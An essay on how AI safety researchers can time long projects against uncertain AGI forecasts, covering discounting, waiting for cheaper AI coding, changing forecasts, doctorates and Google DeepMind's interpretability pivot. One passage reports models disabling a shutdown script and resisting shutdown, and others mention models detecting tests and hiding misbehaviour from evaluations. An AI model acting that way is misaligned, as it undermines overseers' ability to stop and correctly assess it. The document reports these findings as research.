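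An overrun doesn't necessarily change which project she should choose. A and B each require two years of her own work. If that work takes four years instead, a steady hazard reduces the value of both projects by the same proportion, so B is still worth more. If B's six years of waiting also double, A pays off after 4 years and B after 16. At a 10% hazard, A is then worth 0.66 and B only 0.56. She should therefore check the waiting time more carefully than her work schedule, although the schedule is probably easier for her to estimate.

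### Would AI safety research have to wait as long?

Most of the medical delays have no equivalent in AI safety. A new drug goes through ethics review, several rounds of trials, licensing and guideline committees. An AI company can start using a new safety test when one of its teams decides to, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems.

With so few possible users, there is also a real chance that none will want the result. Suppose a company will either use B a year after she finishes it or never use it. B is then better than A if the chance of adoption is above 37% at a 10% hazard, or above 44% at a 25% hazard. The hazard makes little difference because B, if it pays off at all, pays off only a year later than A. In a case like this, she would learn more by asking people at the companies whether they would use B than by refining her timeline.

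A researcher can also make adoption more likely by keeping her method simple. Google DeepMind warns that nobody will use a method in production if it is too complicated. A clear explanation may help as well. One study in the review by Morris and colleagues found that a paper introducing a new statistical technique to medicine took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining such techniques could collect 500 in the same time.

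The clinical-trial evidence about overconfidence probably applies more directly to AI safety, because it concerns how people judge their own plans. The size of the error may differ, since theorists don't have to recruit patients. Agent foundations may be best compared to the papers that scientists recognised late, because hardly anyone is waiting to use its results and the eventual users may work in another field.

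Sometimes people are eager to use a method but have to wait for the problem it solves to appear. Researchers predicted for years that AI models would notice when people were testing them, but apart from minor cases nobody observed this before 2025. A researcher who in 2020 finished a method for suppressing this ability would have waited about five years for a model to use it on, and she could not have predicted that wait from studies of adoption delays.

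## When is it better to wait until the work becomes cheaper?

A researcher who finished her method in 2020, five years before any model needed it, would also have had to write all the code by hand. By 2025, AI could have written much of it for her. This suggests a second kind of timing rule, a delay rule, which postpones a project because the same work will soon take much less effort. Unlike a payoff-time rule, it can apply even to somebody who expects transformative AI in 50 years.

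### Starships and slow computers

The argument for waiting is older than its use in AI research. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asked when a crew should set out for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If they leave soon, a faster ship built later may overtake them, but if every generation reasons like this, nobody ever leaves. Kennedy showed that when speeds grow steadily, there is one departure date that gives the earliest arrival.

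Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, works through his example. At roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe, the voyage would take 12,000 years. If attainable speeds double every century, a crew could wait 690 years, make the trip in 100, and arrive 790 years from now. Kennedy's best departure date, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is about 635 years from now. That voyage would take 145 years, so the crew would arrive about ten years earlier, because waiting another 55 years for the faster ship saves only 45 years of travel.

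In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, had applied similar reasoning to computers. Their paper is partly a joke (a footnote says it took two days to write, and they suggest spending the wait at the beach), but the mathematics is sound. Suppose a computation would take N months on a computer bought today. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, somebody who waits s months before buying one will finish after

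finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

An extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the second term by a proportion of about ln 2 / 18, or one part in 26. So another month of waiting saves more than a month of computing only while the computation would still take more than 26 months. The best moment to start is when the running time has fallen to 26 months, which means that

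best wait = 26 × ln(N / 26)

It is better to delay a 41-month computation by a year. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately. Any computation that would take less than 26 months today should start now.

Some scientists took the 26-month limit seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomy text from 2001, cites it when discussing the parallel computer built for its research, whose processors were already four times slower than newer ones. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same formula in a section on when not to compute, but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

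### From computing time to coding time

The LessWrong post that advises delaying engineering-heavy research, written around New Year 2025, applies this reasoning to AI safety. It suggests assuming that total coding time halves each year, which is a guess. Before starting any large technical project, it says, researchers should write down what they hope to achieve and why they must do it this year, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time in two years. If they have no good answer, the project should stay a written plan for now.

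When coding time halves every year, the 26-month threshold becomes about 17 months. Suppose that Project A, with its two years of work, consisted entirely of coding, and that she worked throughout at the speed available when she started:

| Wait before starting A | Work A then takes | A is finished after | Expected value at 10% hazard | Expected value at 25% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | 0.81 | 0.56 |
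| 6 months | 17 months | 23 months | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 12 months | 24 months | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 30 months | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 3 years | 3 months | 39 months | 0.71 | 0.39 |

She could spend a year on something else, do A in the following year, and finish on the same day as if she had started now. If she waits two years, she finishes A six months later but spends 18 months less on it.

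*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025) gives researchers a version of the 1999 rule. Sohl-Dickstein, who works at Anthropic, says a project should take less time than the timescale on which AI is improving, because otherwise it would be better to wait and use a newer model. He notes with regret that this doesn't favour slow, independent exploration.

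His version doesn't count against short projects. The LessWrong test can, because it considers effort as well as the finishing date. A three-month coding project whose result is usable at once would pass almost any cut-off, and at a 10% hazard it keeps 97% of its value under the discounting rule. In two years, though, the same project would take about three weeks. Waiting would remove about 17% of its expected value and 75% of the work. Even at a 25% hazard, waiting would remove only 41% of the value. So unless somebody needs the result sooner, the project fails the delay rule but easily passes a payoff-time rule. The ten-year study of ageing would fail most payoff-time rules, but faster coding wouldn't shorten it, so the delay rule gives no reason to postpone it.

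This comparison leaves out what she does in the meantime. She can't save up this year's working hours, and in two years all her other coding projects will also take a quarter of the time, so three weeks of her time will be worth more than they are now. If she had only coding projects, postponing them all would leave her idle, so she should begin with the best one. The delay rule is advice about order, which means she should begin with the work that AI won't speed up.

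Suppose half of A is coding, and she also wants to spend a year on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as interviewing people at AI companies about what they would adopt. If she does A first, she finishes it after two years and the interviews after three. If she does the interviews first, she finishes them after one year and A after two and a half. At a 10% hazard, she should start with the interviews if they are worth more than about a quarter as much as A. If AI weren't speeding up coding, they would have to be worth about half as much. Both thresholds barely change at a 25% hazard, so her timeline hardly affects this decision.

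### Which projects shouldn't wait?

The LessWrong post applies the advice to five of its writer's own papers from 2024. One showed how to extract part of a commercial language model. Its timing was right because researchers should normally publish a security flaw at once, although newer AI might have cut the work behind its ten pages of mathematics and algorithms to a few days. A survey of open problems in AI safety was also well timed, as was a paper on what makes models refuse requests, which other researchers soon built on.

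The other two came too early. The paper on the hacking contest had findings that depended on models that are now out of date. A 56-page study of how to check a language model's forecasts for consistency had little immediate use because good AI forecasters didn't exist yet. The writer thought a quick 15-page version might have been more efficient.

The writer concluded that half the papers were mistimed, although the individual verdicts were negative for only two of the five. Conferences had accepted all of them at the first attempt, or seemed likely to, so academic success did not indicate good timing. The audit is one person's judgement of recent work, and the forecasting paper could still prove useful.

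The post exempts several kinds of work from the rule. Looking for a vulnerability can't wait, because attackers may find it first. Work also shouldn't wait if it removes an obstacle for people who are going to tackle a problem anyway, or if it teaches a researcher skills she will need for a long time. The post also exempts experiments on current systems that could inform a debate already under way, and demonstrations meant to draw other researchers into a new area.

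### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Better tools are only one reason a month of work might achieve more later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) compares the other reasons for working sooner or later.

Ord's main argument for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer might learn that another kind was the real danger, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. People see a threat more clearly as it gets closer, so they waste less effort. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

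He also describes kinds of work that gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction, since an earlier correction prevents more waste. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, which helps in every year that follows. A third is growth, which brings in more people and money. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growth eventually levels off and growing too fast can damage a movement.

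The fourth consideration is serial depth. Some research has to be done in many successive stages, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

This is why he wanted most research on specific risks to wait until after the first decade. He allowed some of it earlier, to find out whether a danger was real, give the field academic credibility, or help it raise money.

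That decade is now over, and while Ord was planning in 2014 for AI that experts expected in 25 to 35 years, his own median is now 12 years away. Nearsightedness should matter less now, since researchers can experiment on systems much closer to the ones they worry about. Growth also has less time to produce results, because someone who needs five years of training will have fewer years left to contribute. Serial depth still matters for Project B, because faster coding would shorten the two years of work but not the six years of waiting for other people.

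### Does coding time really halve every year?

The LessWrong post makes an assumption about how fast AI's help is increasing. Most studies measure only how much AI helps at one point in time, and even that has been hard to establish.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

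The first trial covered experts on mature projects, who probably had the least to gain from AI, and the AI tools it tested are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR estimated an overall speedup of about 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour AI.

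METR itself thinks these results are unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the tasks where AI would have saved the most time.

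In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed can overstate the benefit because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise bother to do, such as building an elaborate data dashboard.

The median respondent to this survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. If these estimates are right, the time needed to produce the same value fell by about 35% in the first year and will fall by about 20% in the second. But they are people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. METR's own staff also reported smaller gains than any other group.

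Company records avoid that problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that in June 2025 set itself the goal of doubling output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. By April 2026, the number per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level. The paper's preferred estimate of AI's contribution, after allowing for changes that affected everyone, was a 1.46-fold increase. If hours stayed the same, time per pull request fell by about half using the first figure, in line with the LessWrong post, or by about a third using the second.

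Those gains had drawbacks. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Coding took less human time, but a researcher with a small budget might find that waiting only replaces a shortage of time with a shortage of money.

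The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers a year earlier. AI raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. The release figure leaves out fully autonomous agents, since they can't release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). App stores gained more new apps, but total use of new apps, measured by downloads or numbers of ratings, didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review, test and finish what AI writes.

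A research paper is more like a release than a saved code change, so a researcher who waits should expect a smaller saving than the test implies. If half of a project is coding, and coding time halves each year, the project will take 63% as long in two years as it would now. If coding is 80% of the project, it will take 40% as long. AI researchers told Epoch AI in interviews that forming hypotheses and planning took relatively little of a project's time, which suggests that the coding share can be high. The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did all the engineering for two research papers within six days, but reviewers rejected both. For experiments like those, AI may already be cutting coding time by more than half each year, but it is not doing the same for the judgement that a good paper needs.

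The threshold for waiting rises from 17 months at a rate of 50% a year to 28 months at 35% and 54 months at 20%. On either of the survey's figures, a researcher who only wants to finish a two-year project as early as possible should start now.

### What can go wrong while she waits?

A delay rule can make waiting look sensible every year until it is too late. One commenter on the LessWrong post saw the rule as a reason to prepare for a final safety sprint, arguing that AI will help most just before it becomes too strong to control, but worried about misjudging that moment and acting too late. If a researcher's project matters only before transformative AI, the chance that a two-year wait makes it useless is 19% at a 10% annual hazard and 44% at 25%. A project meant to influence a particular law or a company's next release may have a much earlier deadline.

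The work may also speed up less than expected. Suppose she puts off the all-coding version of A for two years, expecting it to take six months, but coding time falls by only 20% a year. A then takes more than 15 months and is ready after more than three years. Kennedy argued similarly that a starship crew may do better to leave earlier if growth changes, and shouldn't delay in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. She can limit the risk by setting a date to reconsider the project and deciding now how little time it would have to take for her to begin.

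*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. It distinguishes automating processes that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Much of the first kind of automation is possible with existing systems. A researcher could accept this argument and still postpone a particular project, but not wait for a perfect assistant before learning to work with the present ones.

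People also learn by doing the work. A commenter on Centauri Dreams recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine, when a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. By waiting, he would have learned nothing from writing and testing the program. He added that waiting worked for him only because he wasn't the one building the hardware. A safety researcher is in much the same position, since AI companies will improve their coding tools whether or not she waits. (A LessWrong commenter asked whether the advice implied working on AI progress itself, as a crew waiting for a better ship might work on propulsion. That could bring transformative AI forward and leave less time for everything else.)

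The study by He and colleagues gives some support to the argument from practice. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and then kept rising as they used it more. The models were improving over the same months, and productive developers may simply use AI more, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from practice. Still, someone who puts off all her coding until 2028 may use that year's tools less well than she expects. Scientific American describes a related danger for beginners, who may rely on AI so much that they struggle to understand or finish the code it gives them. So a student has more reason than an experienced engineer to do a project now, even an inefficient one, if it teaches her something AI won't soon make unnecessary.

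Ideas also need time to spread, and cheaper code doesn't speed that up, but she may be able to start the process earlier by dividing the project. If she spends three months writing up and publishing the idea behind Project B, she can leave the code until it is cheaper. If the six years of waiting begin when people first read the idea, B pays off after six and a quarter years instead of eight. Its value rises from 1.29 to 1.55 at a 10% hazard, and from 0.30 to 0.50 at 25%. This works only if people will build on an idea before they have seen working code. According to the LessWrong post, they probably won't unless the researcher is already well known or has a definite plan for reaching them, so a newcomer may have to write at least some of the code first.

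## What happens when the forecast keeps changing?

A researcher who postpones part of Project B has to decide about it again next year, when she will have a new forecast even if her view of AI hasn't changed. At a constant 10% hazard, her median is 6.6 years away. If a year passes without transformative AI, the median date moves a year later and is still 6.6 years away, because the odds are the same from any starting point. Project B needs eight years, so a cut-off at the median rejects it every year.

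There is a 12% chance that twenty years pass without transformative AI. By then she would have finished ten A projects, worth a total of 10. If she had chosen B each time, seven projects would be in use, worth a total of 21, with three more yet to come into use. Across all possible arrival dates for AI, the expected value is 3.7 for the A projects and 6.0 for the B projects.

Rejecting B year after year can still be the right choice. At a constant 25% hazard, the discounting rule also picks A every time, and the chance of reaching year twenty is 0.3%. At 10%, rejecting B is already wrong in the first year, and repeating that choice increases the loss.

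If the hazard rises, there is a last sensible date for starting long work. Suppose she is sure that AI will arrive within 20 years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. Her median is ten years away, so B passes the cut-off today, but it stops passing after four years without AI. The discounting rule favours B for five years longer, until 11 of the 20 years remain.

A falling hazard has the opposite effect. The earlier forecast based on Abram's gives AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years and a 3% yearly hazard after that. The median is now 3.8 years away. If AI still hasn't arrived, the median will be 3.8 years away next year, 7.7 the year after, and 12.7 the year after that. B therefore fails the cut-off today but passes in three years, solely because AI hasn't arrived. Similarly, when a reader asked whether another year of data would make its forecasts more certain,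 the AI Futures Project said they might become less certain if AI seemed to be taking longer, partly because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly in later years.

### How much have forecasts moved?

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, have kept an unusually full record of their median dates for AGI. Most of the figures in the table come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The dates in the last row are adjusted by the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April 2026.

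| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Some of their reasons were good. In July 2025, Lifland corrected errors in his model, and in April 2026 both men were responding to faster progress on METR's coding tasks. Other reasons were weaker. Lifland has forgotten why he shortened his forecast in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's April update compared his views with theirs, then rechecked his own numbers, corrected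 himself in the same discussion, and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

Lifland and colleagues made a larger change to their forecast in November. They now see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. From METR's report, they estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even in their most aggressive model.

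These figures don't all describe the same event. Kokotajlo's 2027 median from late 2023 was for AI that could automate 99% of remote jobs, while his recent ones are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Early in 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Several of them compared 2027, which had been the forecasters' single most likely year, with the output of a new model that used Lifland's estimates by default. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when he published the *AI 2027* scenario, and by the time of those reports it had moved to the end of 2030.

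The public forecasts on Metaculus have also moved in both directions. The median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 by August 2025, and November 2030 by October 2026. A researcher who used those medians as a cut-off would have rejected a six-year project, accepted it six months later, and then rejected it again.

| Date | Years to the median | Cut-off rule, six-year project | S(6) |
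|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5.1 | reject | 0.47 |
| August 2025 | 6.9 | accept | 0.55 |
| October 2026 | 4.0 | reject | 0.42 |

The survival probabilities are estimates, interpolated linearly between the published quartiles. The project's discounted value was about a quarter lower at the lowest probability than at the highest. That difference could change a close decision, but most decisions would stay the same.

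An easier question, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median forecast of April 2027 in August 2025 and of September 2027 in October 2026. Comparing the earlier median from this question with the later median from the other question would give an apparent delay of three and a half years that no one had forecast.

The AI Impacts surveys asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would meet an even harder standard, doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The time they expected this to take fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, according to Forethought, but the combined forecast still ranged from a few years to centuries.

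A revision matters more when the forecast date is near. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 to about 2050 between 2018 and early 2020, which lowers B's S(8) only from 0.90 to 0.83, assuming a constant hazard rate. During 2025 his median moved by three and a half years, which raises S(8) from 0.10 to 0.32 on the same assumption. A commenter on Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) argued that the difference between five and ten years matters a great deal to a technical researcher, while the difference between 20 and 25 matters much less.

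### Can she predict the next revision?

If she expects to become more confident next year that AI will arrive by 2032, she should be more confident now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, counting the case in which AI has already arrived as 100%:

P now (arrival by 2032) = average of P next year (arrival by 2032)

This doesn't hold for medians, as the constant-hazard example shows.

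Zvi thinks many people should have made November's revisions months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress, and he worries that others are now overreacting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Most were too slow, including his own, and superforecasters did worse than AI experts. This is a reason to shorten a forecast that relies on those groups. But forecasters overshot in the year covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which concluded that as a group they shouldn't change their views much.

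Much of the evidence behind the latest revision is also secret. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing their report, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. A researcher can reasonably shorten her forecast because of the report, but she can't check how far to shorten it without the redacted data.

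### People who thought it was too late

Ord went ahead with *The Precipice* despite doubting that there was time. It came out in 2020, and he often meets people working on the largest risks who tell him it inspired them. He thinks it is one of the best things he has done. He thought there was no time for a second book, but if he had begun it then, it would have had its effect by about 2025.

Cases on the other side are harder to find. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that an outside mathematician has completed a series of technical checks on the proof, but the institute that offers a prize for proving the hypothesis hasn't yet accepted it. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten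 the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. If the proof holds, AI has overtaken anyone who had spent years on their own proof, without first having to transform the world. Their partial results may still be useful, and it isn't known how many such people there were.

The anecdotes that survive are a biased sample. The author of a successful book has good reason to describe how he nearly didn't write it, while somebody who wasted five years may never mention it. A more basic bias is that transformative AI hasn't arrived, so every long project finished so far was finished before it. Even if the chance of its arriving had been 25% a year since 2020, everyone looking back today would find that there had been time.

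The years that have passed are still some evidence. Six years without transformative AI are about four times as likely at an annual hazard of 5% as at 25%. But this is evidence about the hazard between 2020 and 2026, and few people in this debate think it will be as low over the next six years.

### When should she switch?

Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI when he wrote his post, argued that most of what needs doing is the same across a reasonable range of timelines. He also cited David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology, which is that people tend to act either before they know enough or after change has become difficult. Collingridge recommended taking steps that can be reversed. For a researcher, this means dividing a long project into stages and deciding after each one whether to continue.

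At that point she should compare the time that remains, because the work she has done makes B quicker to finish. Suppose she is one year into B's two years of work when her forecast shortens to a 25% hazard. She can finish B and then do A, or do A and then come back to B:

finish B first: 3 × 0.75^7 + 0.75^3 = 0.82

do A first: 0.75^2 + 3 × 0.75^9 = 0.79

She should finish B, although she would have been right not to start it at that hazard. If she is choosing the order before beginning either project, B should come first only when the hazard is below 16.7%. Once she is halfway through B, she should finish it unless the hazard is above about 28%. So she shouldn't change her plans while her median moves between 2.1 and 3.8 years. This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, because her reason for continuing is that B now needs less work. Switching usually has other drawbacks, such as having to relearn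 a project after two years away or letting down a collaborator, and these widen the range in which she should continue.

### A project in two stages

Staging matters most when the first stage leaves a researcher with something useful. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that AI arrives during the next year. If it doesn't, she will learn whether the hazard from then on is 40% a year (70% likely) or 5% a year (30% likely).

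B now has two one-year stages. If the news is bad, she can spend the second year turning her half-finished work into a tool that is worth 0.4 as soon as it is ready. If the news is good, she finishes B as planned. The middle columns give the value of each plan once she has heard the news.

| Plan | Hazard turns out to be 40% (63% chance) | Hazard turns out to be 5% (27% chance) | Expected value today |
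|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Do B whatever happens | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| Start B, then decide after a year | 0.24 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The chances in the headings add up to 90% because there is a 10% chance that AI arrives in the first year, which would make every plan worthless. B is slightly worse than A if she has to commit to it, but clearly better if she can change course. Her median forecast today is less than three years away, so under the cut-off rule she would not have started the first stage.

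The advantage depends on the tool's value. If her half-finished work could yield only a tool worth less than about 0.18, she should do A. She should therefore prefer intermediate results that are usable on their own, even if a different first stage would bring the final result a little closer.

Whether the review helps also depends on how reliable the news is. Suppose it is wrong a quarter of the time. She should then finish B even after bad news, because stopping would risk losing something worth 2.10 to gain something worth 0.24. Since she would finish B either way, the review achieves nothing, and A is again narrowly the best plan. In this example, she should act on the news only if it is right more than about 82% of the time. A forecast that moves later one year and earlier the next may not be that reliable.

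### Should she start a doctorate?

A doctorate is a long project that already comes in stages, and the choice is whether to start, defer or leave early. Suppose a student could do work worth 1 a year if she started now. During a five-year doctorate she would produce 0.5 a year, and afterwards 2 a year for a long career. The doctorate therefore costs her c = 0.5 a year until she finishes and gains her g = 1 a year from then on. With n years left and a steady hazard, she should start or continue if

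S(n) > c / (c + g)

which in her case is one third.

| Years left | Leave, or don't start, if the yearly hazard is above | Median at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 24% | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 31% | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 42% | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 67% | 0.6 years |

At a 25% hazard, she shouldn't start. If her forecast rises to 25% after she has finished one year, she should leave, though by a small margin. If it rises after she has finished two, she should stay. A cut-off at the median would have her leave whenever the median is closer than her graduation, which is too early on these figures. That cut-off is correct only if c and g are equal, for example if the doctorate raised her later output to 1.5 a year instead of 2.

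Deferring costs little at a 10% hazard. Starting now is worth 12.5, starting after a year of other work is worth 12.1, and never starting is worth 9.0. So she might wait if the university will keep her place and she expects to know much more in a year. (Waiting for AI to make the research cheaper is a separate reason.)

She could also start now and leave if the news is bad. Suppose that in a year she will know whether the hazard is 5% or so high that she should be working already. Starting now loses her 0.5 in that first year. Deferring delays her better years by one year, which loses her about 1.16 if the hazard turns out to be 5%. She should start now if she thinks the chance of good news is above 43%, provided she really would leave after bad news. Many students would find it hard to leave once they had a supervisor, friends and a half-written thesis.

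She can also make the doctorate less risky by choosing papers that people can use as soon as she publishes them. If that raised her output as a student from 0.5 to 0.9 a year, c would fall to 0.1, and starting the doctorate would make sense at any hazard up to about 38%.

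## Does following the rule mean abandoning the field?

A student who leaves her doctorate because she now expects advanced AI sooner may still think her subject matters and may hope to return to it. But to her former colleagues, she looks much like someone who has decided the subject was a mistake. People in AI safety sometimes accuse each other of giving up on the field's hardest problems, and they can mean several things by it.

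A researcher might judge a programme false, meaning that it couldn't succeed however long people worked on it, or too slow, meaning that it could succeed but not before transformative AI arrives. She might leave it to others because she thinks enough people already work on it, or that they are better at it than she is. Or its funder might stop paying for the work and stop training newcomers, so that even people who still believe in it can't easily continue.

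A payoff-time rule can only show that a programme is too slow. To find out whether a forecast is behind someone's decision to leave a field, we can ask whether she would return if she learned that transformative AI was 50 years away. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, for example, makes a case that doesn't depend on timelines. It points out that people can't spell out how they make their own decisions, and argues that there may be no explanation of a terabyte-sized model short enough for a person to grasp. Someone who left mechanistic interpretability for that reason wouldn't return just because she had more time.

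### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The best-documented case is less clear-cut. On 1 December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, announced that over the past year it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now looks for problems that affect whether AGI goes well, prefers those that suit its members' skills, and measures progress with tests on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

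One of its studies shows what this means in practice. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the script that would do this. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two instructions came first. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. (Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted.)

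One of the team's two main reasons for the change is that AI has improved. Models now do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as detecting that they are being tested, so there is more to study that bears directly on safety.

The other reason is disappointment with the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders, which the team spent much of 2024 working on, leave out part of a network's activity, and this error shows no sign of going away. Networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Some researchers build networks that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

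Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the contrast worse. The model had appeared to misbehave in 0% of the tests, but the true figure was roughly 8%. Researchers discovered this by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts and subtracting the difference. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

### How much did the timeline matter?

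The announcement starts from the premise that the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. The team supports this partly with its argument about feedback, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. It also puts enough probability on AGI within 2 to 5 years to especially value work that pays off in that window. Using a version of the leverage argument, it argues that scenarios where AGI arrives that soon are the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since today's systems will resemble the ones that matter. The team says that either feedback or short timelines alone would be enough to motivate some of its approach.

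The team claims that it would have changed direction in much the same way without a short timeline, and most of the evidence supports this. It attributes the change to AI progress and the field's results, not to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda gave the same reasons, disappointing tools and better models, and didn't mention AGI timelines.

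But the two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. The team can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment, and a slow programme is a worse bet when there may be little time left. In summarising its central claim, the team also mentions that timelines are plausibly short, and it accepts that people confident of very long ones won't share some of its urgency. Disappointing results probably account for most of the change, and the short timeline made the team less willing to wait for better ones. If the team learned that AGI was 50 years away, it might allow more time for exploration, but it probably wouldn't return to complete reverse-engineering until the approach did better on practical tests.

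The team anticipated the accusation that it was giving up, and answered "Maybe?" It no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering and leaves that work to others, because it thinks the practical approach will be useful sooner and gives it a better chance of making AGI go well. It doesn't want everybody to follow, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, but it says the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with the practical approach.

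### Ngo's charge

Richard Ngo began his comment on the announcement by objecting to asking for payoff dates, then made a much broader complaint. He listed kinds of work that he thought weren't even aiming to solve AI misalignment, including tests of what models can do, forecasting scenarios, frightening demonstrations, and policy efforts such as the Californian AI bill SB-1047. He wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up," and most of the field seemed to him to be working towards a persuasive memo for politicians.

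He thought many older researchers had given up too, but that they at least knew what they had given up on, because they had once tried to understand intelligence itself. He worried that the next generation would stop trying before it knew that understanding intelligence was a possible goal.

After some pushback, Ngo edited the comment to say that this part wasn't mainly about Nanda or his team. He explained that he had conflated two complaints. The first was that the people on his list had stopped trying to make models more aligned and hoped to get results through politics. The second was that other people were still trying, but as engineers looking for techniques that work. He wanted more people to try as scientists, by which he meant doing work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution would succeed.

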